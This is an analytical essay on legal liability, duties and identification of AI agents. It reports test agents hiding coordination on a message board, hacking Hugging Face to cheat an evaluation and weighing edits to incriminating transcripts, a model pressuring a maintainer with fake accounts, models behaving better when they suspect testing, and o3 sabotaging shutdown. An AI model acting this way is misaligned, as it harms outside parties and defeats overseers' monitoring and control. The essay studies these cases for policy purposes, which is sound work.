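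The law can hold an AI system liable without shielding the people behind it. A human employee who injures a customer at work is personally liable, and the employer is usually liable too. Arbel and colleagues want the option of holding an AI agent to account "either in addition to or instead of" the humans behind it, and only the "instead of" cases would shield those humans. A legislature that created AI persons and left every existing claim against developers and users untouched would take nothing away from victims. The industry might try to block such a law, though, since limited liability is the main thing a developer stands to gain from AI personhood.

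### Owners out of reach

Holding a human responsible also requires a human whom the court can find and who can pay. Arbel and colleagues note that the principal may be dead, abroad, judgment-proof or impossible to locate. These problems also arise without AI, as with hit-and-run drivers, but AI may make them more common. Anyone with a cheap computer and a freely available model can run an agent that deals with strangers all over the world, and someone who expects to be liable for the agent's acts has good reason to make it hard to trace.

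The extreme case is the ownerless agent that Leibo and colleagues describe. Somebody designs an AI system to seek funding and pay its own server costs. The owner dies, and the system keeps running for years before it causes harm. Or the agent grows out of open-source code that programmers around the world have contributed to, and nobody can say whose it is. In either case, the legal system would not find a person to hold responsible.

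Leibo and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment, and ordinary law already resolves part of it. When people die, their property passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state. Heirs would quickly claim an agent that held a lot of money. The gap arises when nobody knows the agent exists, or when its records don't identify anyone behind it, because the victim then has no one to sue. Strict liability would not help, since it removes the need to prove fault but doesn't identify a defendant. For this case at least, there is an argument for allowing a claim against the agent and whatever it holds, as maritime law can allow a claim against a ship.

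### When only the agent knows its plans

Arbel and colleagues think that holding an AI's owner liable is not enough, even if the owner is solvent, local and easy to identify. They imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage when the law can hold only Wal-Mart liable. Sometimes Wal-Mart should pay, for instance if a manager ordered the killing or ignored obvious warnings. Usually, though, the company could not have known about the attack, while the employee knew and could have prevented it simply by not committing it. If the law could not hold the employee liable, it would leave out the only party who could certainly have prevented the harm.

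Arbel and colleagues argue that AI agents are in the employee's position. Developers train a model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and the model may generalise from these examples in ways that nobody intended. A puppy taught not to urinate in the living room may similarly conclude that the bedroom is allowed. Developers also train models to persist with long tasks, which Arbel and colleagues think makes the models inclined to pursue goals as well as able to. The user sees only a small part of what the agent does, and checking every step would cost more than the agent saves.

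The analogy is flawed because an AI developer has kinds of control over its agents that Wal-Mart lacks over its employees. A developer can do something like reading an agent's thoughts, rewriting its character and testing it on a job a thousand times in simulation before release. If the developer must pay for all the harm, it has a reason to use these powers, and it can refuse to release an agent that it cannot make safe enough. The question then becomes how well developers can predict and monitor their agents in practice, and events in the summer of 2026 provided some evidence. It also remains open whether an AI agent would respond to a legal threat as an employee might.

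### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI wanted to measure how well several of its models, chiefly an unreleased research model, could exploit software weaknesses. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

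Since May, however, agents in training had been leaving each other messages in an internal service for distributing software, and some had used it to reach the internet. OpenAI's security team noticed a break-in to the service in early July, rebuilt it and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had a new message board. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents began to look for the answers elsewhere. Between 10 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face, using login credentials they had found online and previously unknown flaws, and took more credentials and a limited amount of private data.

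The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and OpenAI writes that no human directed them to do it. In its written reasoning, one agent noted that the access was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against reaching its goal. Others called the activity unethical and refused to take part. This is roughly the kind of case Arbel and colleagues have in mind, since the agents had information about the coming harm that no human at OpenAI had at the time.

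OpenAI could have had advance warning of the Hugging Face breach. It had software that reads models' reasoning and raises an alarm, but it was not running that software on these tests. OpenAI later found that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tests also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, which cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in a later test. One internal team had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who handled the July break-in did not understand what the board was.

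Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, base their case for corporate responsibility on such failures. They count 64 days from the first warning signs to the end, and note that after a monitoring alert on 27 June, staff advised against stopping the tests. They object to the phrase "rogue agents" because it presents a series of management decisions as an accident of nature, and they warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may end up making the company's defence for it.

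They are persuasive on fault, because they give a claimant in negligence a strong list of precautions that the defendant had available and did not use. They go too far when they treat the agents' outputs as simply the result of human decisions. Peter Salib, who co-wrote the Wal-Mart analogy, says in the podcast *Peter Salib on the Legal and Policy Ramifications* (Frazier, Salib and Patja, 2026) that people at OpenAI really did not want their models to hack Hugging Face, and that clever people were trying to prevent it. A company can be negligent even while its staff try to prevent the harm. Salib also says that the agents looked into editing the transcripts that would have given them away, and reading an agent's reasoning works as a precaution only while the agent leaves a truthful record.

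### Who answered for it

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. It had recovered more than 17,000 recorded actions, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports, and could tell that an autonomous system was responsible. But in the disclosure, which Cyber Daily quotes, it wrote that the model was "still not known". OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company made the connection the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. (Salib recalls that Hugging Face identified OpenAI first, which does not fit Hugging Face's statement of 16 July.)

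For five days, the victim had detailed evidence but no defendant. That changed because OpenAI discovered its own role and admitted it. Salib says that AI companies have no duty to disclose such incidents, and Frazier adds that state incident-reporting laws probably do not cover this one. Anthropic's case is more worrying. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed its own test records and found that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from an American law firm, reports that two of the three had not noticed. Those two could not have sued anybody until Anthropic told them. If the agents had belonged to a criminal running a free model on rented servers, nobody would have come forward. These cases lacked thin identity, the reliable link from an AI's action to a human or company behind it.

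Once OpenAI had come forward, investigators and litigants had a company to pursue. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states. On 29 September a nonprofit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued the company in a California court. "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents," the complaint reads, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST wants an injunction (a court order) against further unauthorised access to other people's computers. It relies on section 1714.46 to block the argument that the agents acted alone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop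 its AI agents hacking again*. The agents did not attack LASST itself, which bases its claim on the work and resources it diverted to respond to the incident. A judge could reject the suit on that ground without deciding who answers for an AI agent.

Intent is the harder problem. California's computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission. LASST alleges that the agents knew, and that OpenAI's employees or officers either knew or were wilfully blind. If a court found that no human knew, section 1714.46 would not help, because it bars a defence but does not establish that anyone knew. LASST would then have to persuade the court that an AI agent can know something and that its knowledge counts as the company's.

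Federal law has the same difficulty. Cohen and colleagues point to a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that covers reckless damage, and suggest that testing hacking agents with the safeguards off and a route to the internet could be reckless. But the words they quote apply only to someone who "intentionally accesses" the computer, so recklessness about the damage is not enough. Their comparison with Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through American computer networks in 1988, has the same flaw. Morris may not have intended the damage, but he wrote the program to get into other people's machines, whereas OpenAI's staff had tried, however inadequately, to keep the agents contained. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible similar gap in Britain, where the legislation dates from 1990 and does not clearly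 make it an offence to release a harmful system carelessly or recklessly.

The incident revealed a gap in responsibility, but a much narrower one than people usually mean by that phrase. The victim eventually learned who was behind the agents, the company could afford to pay, and there was ample evidence of carelessness. The gap may be the lack of a guilty mind, which some offences require.

The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes that whoever deploys an AI system should answer for its acts as if they were the deployer's own. Where the law requires intent, the court would look at the AI's intent. Under this rule, the law would treat OpenAI itself as having hacked Hugging Face. This is the simplest version of human responsibility, and it makes the AI's state of mind decisive while giving the AI no legal status. The rule seems sound for compensation,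 but as criminal law it could convict a company of deliberately doing something everyone in it was trying to prevent.

A new offence of recklessly releasing or testing a dangerous system would be fairer, because it would punish people for what they actually did. Gervais and Nay also favour offences based on recklessness and endangerment. The new offence would have covered the decision to run these tests without monitors, if a jury found that decision reckless. Neither rule would work for an agent that still pays its own server bills years after its owner's death, because there would be no deployer left to charge.

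## Can an AI system have legal duties of its own?

OpenAI instructs its models to comply with applicable laws. Taken literally, this instruction imposes no duties on them, because laws apply to persons and no country treats an AI system as a legal person. If an agent breaks into a bank's computers, the people behind it may have committed a crime, but the agent has not, because no law applies to it.

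Telling an AI agent to follow the law means little if the agent has no legal duties. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the law-grounding problem and compares the instruction to telling cows or rocks to follow the law. The problem also makes vicarious liability harder to apply, because a court would have to find that the agent itself had broken a duty before it could hold a company liable as the agent's employer.

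A legislature could get round the problem by treating an AI agent as having broken the law if a human who did the same thing would have. O'Keefe calls this the fictive approach. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 Rhode Island bill that takes it. The bill would make some developers strictly liable for certain injuries to third parties when a model's conduct would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind did the same. O'Keefe prefers the "actual" approach, which imposes the duty on the agent itself.

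The main argument for the actual approach is that comparisons with humans will get harder. An agent can copy itself, erase its memory or negotiate with hundreds of people at once, and a jury cannot easily imagine a human doing the same. The comparison also fails for laws written only for AI agents, such as a statute requiring them to identify themselves as AI, because no human could break such a law.

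Both difficulties partly remain under O'Keefe's solution. Judges who impose a duty of care directly on an agent still have to decide how careful it should be when it holds hundreds of conversations at once. And a legislature could impose the identification rule on whoever deploys the agent. For an ordinary fraud, the two approaches should give the same result.

### Duties without rights

In the *Fordham Law Review*, O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", because an agent can read a law, work out what it requires and change its behaviour accordingly. An entity is a legal actor if the law imposes duties on it and treats some acts as its own, even if it has no rights. They write that nobody blames the knife for a stabbing, but that if a knife could tell that its owner was about to commit murder, and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to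 do so.

This is close to what Kurki calls purely onerous personhood, though O'Keefe and colleagues say that a legal actor is not a legal person. The difference in wording could matter in states such as Idaho and Utah, which ban AI personhood. A legislature there might be able to put duties on AI agents without repealing its ban.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites a less objectionable precedent than slavery, Spain's *entidades sin personalidad jurídica*, or entities without legal personality. Under Spanish tax law, for instance, an estate that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax although it is not a legal person. But somebody else files the estate's tax return, just as the office-holders act for the Whanganui River, so the Spanish example gives little guidance on an entity that must obey the law itself.

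In August 2025 more than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge. Several participants argued that giving agents duties without any rights would be unworkable, because a fair ruling on whether an agent broke a duty might require a lawyer for the agent, a right of appeal and the usual defences (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues accept the point but expect that agents would need far fewer rights than most legal persons have. How many rights an agent needs probably depends on who is penalised for a breach. If only the developer is penalised, the developer can hire the lawyer and bring the appeal.

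Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, takes a stricter view of AI systems as business managers. Managers owe fiduciary duties, which require them to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must. Rhee argues that nothing should run a firm unless the law can impose such duties on it and hold it accountable, so an AI manager would have to be capable of being a legal person. The accountability requirement is a good objection to a scheme that expects the agent to pay for its own breaches, since a legal actor without rights owns nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid this objection because their scheme sanctions people instead.

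### Who is sanctioned for a breach

The proposal centers on the design requirement. A law-following agent works loyally for its principal but refuses illegal orders and refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when doing so serves the principal. A henchman may look law-abiding for long periods, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a traffic stop that could expose the drugs.

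The proposed requirement is modeled on company law, which tries to prevent lawbreaking as well as punish it. American states grant charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. Directors who deliberately cause a company to break the law violate their duty of good faith. Unlike companies, AI agents have developers who can shape their dispositions directly.

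The sanctions would fall on people and companies that develop, possess, deploy or use henchmen. In O'Keefe and colleagues' sample rules, a developer might have to take reasonable care that an agent is law-following, a deployer might be strictly liable if the agent is not law-following, and a user might be liable only for knowingly using a lawless agent. Possible penalties include punitive damages for reckless developers and civil fines even when nobody was hurt.

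These sanctions apply when a badly designed agent breaks a law. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that even a well-designed agent will occasionally break the law, and they leave that case to ordinary liability rules.

Some workshop participants worried that discussing an agent's duties would draw attention away from its developer. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the agent's duties define what its developer has to ensure. This answers the worry as far as sanctions go, but it also makes the agent's duty look dispensable, because a legislature could get nearly the same result by listing what a deployed agent must never do. The duty adds most when a list couldn't cover everything the agent must not do, because it incorporates a whole body of law, including later changes. It adds least for an agent with no owner, because there is nobody to sanction.

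O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents checked before they are deployed in government, because American law gives the state and its officials various immunities that often prevent victims of official misconduct from suing. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate, and the agents hack the candidate's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a duty to disobey that order. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter public version of the argument, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) call for proof that agents will obey the law, even when ordered to break it, before anyone entrusts them with government power.

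They are less sure about private business, where licensing every agent could slow innovation and restrict personal liberty. They therefore also consider milder rules, such as making developers publish which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

### Winning a contract by deceit

Suppose a small cleaning firm tells its AI agent to win a contract with a hospital. The agent works out that one rival can offer a lower price. Matching that price would cost the firm £30,000 in profit. The agent could instead send the rival a fake email from the hospital saying that the bidding deadline has been extended by a week. The rival would then bid too late.

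A henchman would compare the expected cost of the lie with the cost of the price cut. If the chance of discovery is 10% and the damages would be £200,000, the lie has an expected cost of £20,000, which is £10,000 less than the price cut, so the henchman would send the email. A law-following agent would rule the email out before comparing costs.

To hold that the agent broke a duty, a court would first need a rule that imposes one. In English law the obvious rule is the tort of deceit. The speaker must make a false statement, knowingly or recklessly, and intend someone to act on it, and that person must act on it and suffer a loss as a result.

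The court would then need a test for knowledge and intent. O'Keefe and colleagues offer several that could be combined:

- **Information supplied.** The law could treat an agent as knowing whatever was in its input. The tender documents, with the true deadline, were.
- **Written reasoning.** A line such as "if they believe the new date, they will miss the deadline" would be good evidence of intent.
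- **Internal computations.** Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal calculations represent. It might one day show whether an agent foresaw a result.
- **No mental element at all.** A court could ask whether a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest marking the resulting offence with an asterisk, as in "deceptive business practice*", to keep it apart from the human one.

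Participants at the workshop split evenly on whether courts judging humans should look for the state of mind the person actually experienced or the one that best explains the person's behaviour. For AI systems, most chose the one that best explains behaviour. The cleaning firm's agent would be guilty under all four tests, and many real frauds would be as easy to decide.

Carelessness is harder to judge. Suppose the agent sends no email but writes in its bid that the rival was once fined for safety breaches. It took the claim from an old web page about another company with a similar name. In most American states, a private claimant in a defamation case must show at least that the speaker was careless about the truth, so the court must decide how much checking to expect from software.

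One answer is to expect an AI system to act as a reasonable human would. O'Keefe and colleagues report research in which language models judged carelessness much as human jurors do. Both gave more weight to how common a precaution is than to its cost and effectiveness. But an AI agent can search a public register in seconds, so a human standard may be too low.

Under another proposal discussed at the workshop, an AI system's conduct would be unreasonable if it caused injury more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same thing. That might suit driverless cars, which make millions of similar trips. It is less useful for a false sentence in a bid, because nobody keeps statistics on those. And as AI systems took over a field, the average would mostly reflect their own performance. Unless they all performed equally well, some would always be worse than average, and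 so be judged unreasonable, however safe they had become.

Finally, the court would have to settle the conflict between the agent's loyalty to the firm and its duty to the rival. Under existing agency law, a human agent must obey lawful instructions, but has no duty to obey unlawful ones and is personally liable for carrying them out. Under the same rule, the AI agent would owe the firm the best honest bid it can make. It should refuse to send the email and should probably tell the firm why. The proposal requires only refusal, so it leaves open whether the agent should also warn the hospital when a user insists on the lie.

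Conflicts in which nobody breaks the law are harder to resolve. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from August 2026, describes Christina Lee's work on developers as "shadow principals". A developer can set up a shopping agent to favour retailers that share revenue with the developer, and the user never sees the instruction. A duty to follow the law does not help that user unless some law requires loyalty to users. Participants in Cambridge overwhelmingly thought that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for fiduciary duties, and some would extend the duties to the general public. That extension seems a mistake, because an agent that owes loyalty to everyone has to weigh interests in every case, and a court would find it much harder to tell whether the agent had weighed them properly than whether it had lied.

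If the agent did send the false email, the rival would want compensation from the cleaning firm. Vicarious liability would still not apply on the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's reasoning, because a legal actor is not a person. A statute that created legal actors would therefore have to make their principals expressly liable for their wrongs. The hospital might also have a remedy, since O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that people could cancel disadvantageous contracts that a henchman had led them into.

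In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act. According to The Regulatory Review, the bill would require consumer-facing agents to have documented, limited authorisation from their users and to keep records of their actions. In a dispute like the cleaning firm's, such records could show whether the owner had asked for the lie.

### Vague, unjust and conflicting laws

Lawyers often disagree about what a law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an AI agent in doubt might act on its prediction of how a court would rule. The prediction would have to ignore some things, such as the chance of bribing a judge, hiding evidence or obtaining a presidential pardon. American federal judges already make predictions of this limited kind when they apply state law on a point that the state's highest court has not settled. The method fails for rules that rarely reach a court, including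 many that bind the executive branch.

O'Keefe and colleagues would let agents run some legal risk rather than require perfect obedience, because people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. Participants in Cambridge gave the example of European data protection law, which would burden businesses far more if software applied every rarely enforced provision to the letter. O'Keefe and colleagues have not said how much risk they would allow, and the figure matters because agents can make so many decisions. If agents made a million borderline decisions, each with a 5% chance of being illegal, they would break the law about 50,000 times.

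Unjust laws are a more serious problem. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to develop. They would limit the duty mainly to core rules, such as central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, and they do not rule out agents also using moral reasoning. They also compare the law with the likely alternative, the values of the companies that build the agents. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator, which had been adjusted to show a wider range of people, produced images of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Critics took this as a sign that a few companies were building their employees' politics into their products. A democratic legislature has a better claim than these companies to set limits for everyone, and courts can settle disputes about what those limits mean.

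That argument is weaker the less democratically the law is made. In a dictatorship, an agent that follows the law would refuse to help a dissident distribute a banned pamphlet. Limiting the duty to core rules helps only if someone other than the dictator chooses those rules.

Conflicts between countries' laws get little attention. O'Keefe and colleagues set their scenarios entirely within the United States. This hardly matters for the cleaning firm, because fraud is illegal almost everywhere. But if one country orders a company to hand over customer data and another forbids it, no agent can obey both. Companies already face such conflicts, and some respond by leaving one of the countries. A deployer could likewise keep an agent from working in one of them, though this would make the agent less appealing if its selling point is that it can deal with anyone.

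The proposal would also give governments unusual power over AI agents. If every agent followed court rulings, a single trial judge with an eccentric reading of a statute could change how all of them behave at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about agents' duties first to a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country.

They raise the harder question of whether Congress could require the government's AI agents to refuse an interpretation of the law adopted by the American president, who can issue interpretations that bind the executive branch. They leave the answer open, though much of the value of their scheme depends on it. Law-following agents would obstruct a president who ordered an obvious crime, but they might not if the president's lawyers had the authority to declare the order legal.

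### Do agents keep to rules they can state?

Current models know a good deal of law. O'Keefe and colleagues report that in 2023 GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. Models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. GPT-5 later scored almost twenty percentage points above GPT-3.5 on LegalBench. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams in the spring of 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 earned nothing higher than a B in 2022. But a model that knows the law may still break it, and none of these tests measures compliance.

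The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found better evidence by accident. When it tests new models for dangerous abilities, it deliberately gives them open internet access and turns off some safety filters. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had acted against real people or organisations outside the test in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

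In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Mythos 5 as telling the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." AISI says the attempt did no real-world harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless considered the behaviour severe.

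The model had a possible excuse. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the agents to stay off the internet, and that its researchers did not know when the agent understood that its actions were real. If the agent thought its targets were characters in a simulation, it was not knowingly harming anyone.

In October, AISI examined this excuse by replaying the test in simulations (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. Models from other companies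 behaved similarly, though the behaviour was most prominent in Mythos 5.

The model concluded, for bad reasons, that the targets in the replays were simulated, and it was right. The replays are therefore weaker evidence of what it would do to people it fully believed were real. The simulated targets don't explain the original incident, in which the maintainer was real.

Anthropic found a similar pattern when it investigated other incidents from its models' tests. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it showed what Anthropic calls recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

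Given these findings, a court testing what an agent knew would do better to ask what a reasonable agent would have concluded from the same evidence than to take the agent's written reasoning at face value. This is one of the tests O'Keefe and colleagues propose. If a court accepted the written reasoning, Mythos 5 would have a defence of honest mistake whenever it had written that its victims were not real, and developers might come to benefit from agents that reason this way. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

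Newer models do not always behave better. AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from suspecting a test.

Training can change how agents behave. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, though the training concerned other people's choices. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why. Training on cases like those in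 the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

The study is encouraging for law-following AI because no developer could train an agent on every situation that the criminal law covers. But it tested older models, and its most striking result comes from a single test. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in a December 2026 update on the team's priorities that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

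If a regulator licensed AI agents based on their scores on a published test of legal compliance, developers could train on similar cases, and the scores would rise even if the agents had not become more law-abiding elsewhere. The regulator would learn more from unpublished cases in areas of law that the developer had not trained for, especially if the cases gave the agent no hint that it was being tested.

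## How can the law tell which AI system did the harm?

Even if a court accepts that an AI agent can break a legal duty, it still has to find out which agent broke it. Identifying a human suspect is a matter of evidence, because each person has one body that cannot be duplicated. An AI agent has no body, and within minutes it can copy itself, divide a job among the copies, combine their results and delete them all.

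Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. A householder lets the Claude app fix a slow internet connection, and Claude starts 17 copies of itself. Some test the network, and others consult a service based on GPT-7. A group of small open-source agents, the Qwens, examines the router and looks for nearby access points. Alexa, which runs the household's devices, coordinates with the others and after 20 minutes offers a 60% improvement. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on the door about what they call a federal crime. One or more of the AIs found a weakness and entered default passwords, so the home network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's.

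The logs show that an agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes, but nobody claims that agent. The Qwens no longer exist. They had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, which says its AIs only pass on data from users.

The human suspects include the householder, the companies that built the four kinds of AI, and whoever runs MeshBoost. A variation on the story adds a criminal, who gets one copy of GPT-7 to hijack home networks through "optimization" services. 15 Qwens help it set a trap, and an innocent Claude falls into it. The AI suspects are hard even to count, because Claude and its 17 copies could be one agent or 18, and the GPT-7 service might be a separate agent or part of the same team.

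Every simple rule for counting AI systems fails in some cases. Counting each model as one system may group together copies with opposing instructions, and counting each instance separately may pick out one that is gone within seconds. Tracking an agent over time is also unreliable, because its owner can replace its model, instructions and memories one after another until nothing of the original remains. When an agent copies itself, it may also be unclear which copy is the original. Arbel and colleagues propose treating whatever acts together towards the same goals as one agent. But nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

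The Hugging Face intrusion raised the same difficulty. OpenAI's technical report names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model. A penalty on a whole model could have punished the agents that refused to take part as well as those that broke in.

### Thin and thick identity

Thin identity is the link from an AI's action to a human or company. Banks establish a similar link when they check who their customers are, so that investigators can trace a payment to a person. With thin identity, a victim can sue an agent's owner, a prosecutor can charge its user, and a regulator can check that a medical agent comes from a licensed firm.

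The link between a harm and the AI system that caused it can be missing even when the company responsible is looking for it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI learned that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

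Thick identity means distinguishing one AI actor with stable goals from all others, so that a sanction reaches the right one. Arbel and colleagues explain it with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If people blame Anna for whatever either twin does wrong, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to whatever Betty does, and may give Betty her savings so that no court can seize them. To deter this pair, the law must punish both. Similarly, a Brazilian court ordered two real twins to pay child support after a DNA test could not show which of them was the father and neither would admit it.

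How much identification a court needs depends on the sanction. Thin identity is enough to make an owner or developer pay. A court needs thick identity to deter an agent by fining it, because otherwise the fine may fall on something with different goals. Paying a victim out of an agent's funds requires less, since the court only has to connect the harmful act to the funds, as it connects a collision to a ship. Shutting an agent down requires finding every copy that would carry on with the same plan, or stopping a wider group and accepting that some harmless agents will stop too.

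Thick identity is essential mainly for deterrence, so Arbel and colleagues go too far when they write that any scheme for governing AIs themselves will fail without it.

### How an A-corp would work

Their solution to both problems is the A-corp, or algorithmic corporation, a company that humans own and AI agents run. It would work as follows:

1. One or more humans set up the company and disclose that they own it. Later changes of ownership take effect only when they are on the public record.
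2. The company becomes a legal person, which can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners normally risk only what they have put in.
3. A national registry lists the company under a unique number, with its owners and its public keys, which are codes that let anyone check its digital signature.
4. The owner gives an AI manager the matching private key, which is secret. Whatever holds this key can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits.
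5. The manager issues tokens, which are limited permissions, to other agents. One token might allow purchases of up to $100, and another might expire after a day.
6. A bank or supplier checks an agent's signature and permissions against the registry before dealing with it. A transaction outside the permissions fails, like a card payment above the limit.

The technology is ordinary, and web browsers already check the identity of websites in much the same way billions of times a day. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a shorter version of the argument on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, criticises Argentina's bill on automated companies for lacking registries, keys and disclosure of owners.

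An agent's act would legally count as the company's own if, and only if, the agent did it under the company's digital certificate. The company could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent had acted outside its job, as the employer of a human wrongdoer sometimes can.

Suppose the householder in the story had owned an A-corp and Claude held its master key. One copy of Claude might have permission to inspect the network's settings but not change them, and the Qwens could look at nearby routers and take notes. If an agent bought a service from MeshBoost, the purchase would carry a signature, and investigators could trace it from the token to the master key and then to the owner.

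The break-in itself would leave no such trail, because the agent could enter a router's default password without signing anything. The rule that an unsigned act is not the company's act suits contracts, because a supplier can refuse an unsigned order. But the same rule would reward agents for not signing when they wrong strangers. A statute would need a separate rule for such wrongs, for example that an A-corp is liable for anything done with its computers or its money. Investigators would then have to trace the computers, much as they do now.

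### Would stable identity emerge by itself?

The A-corp supplies thin identity for signed acts, because they can be traced through the registry to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues claim that the A-corp would also produce thick identity, without anyone having to work out the goals of the agents inside it.

AI agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, and an A-corp would be their lawful way to hold both. An AI manager that shared its key with an agent pursuing other goals could lose both, because that agent might spend the company's money on its own projects, or break the law and leave the company to pay the damages. The manager would therefore give broad powers only to agents that share its goals, and narrow powers to the rest.

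One copy of Claude might have instructions to book a flight to Istanbul, while another has instructions to book the same traveller to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other copy research taxis to the airport, and allow it more as trust grows. The Copenhagen copy may accept because it can achieve nothing without resources. Companies whose managers choose badly would waste their money, run out of compute and disappear. Those that survived would each behave like one agent with coherent goals, so a court could usefully fine them.

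The need for compute is the strongest part of this argument. Arbel and colleagues compare a model's weights without resources to DNA in a test tube, and sellers of compute might well prefer a customer they can sue. But an agent can run on its operator's own machine, or one it has broken into. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites October 2026 research by Anthropic on whether models could copy themselves without access to a data centre. An agent with a ten-minute task also has little reason to care whether its company will have money next month. The argument works best for long-running agents that buy what they need lawfully.

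To share control only with like-minded agents, a manager must know its own goals and judge those of others. Arbel and colleagues point to early research suggesting that language models have some access to their own internal states, but concede that a model may not know its own goals, let alone those of a model from another company. Even an exact copy can be a rival, because if an agent's goal is to be the one that helps the user, a copy that helps first frustrates that goal.

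There is a little evidence on whether models care about their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told models that this was their only copy and that they would never run again, the models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. Arbel and colleagues suggest that at least some models care about their copies as well as themselves. But the added words also emphasised that the shutdown would be permanent, which may have been enough to change the behaviour.

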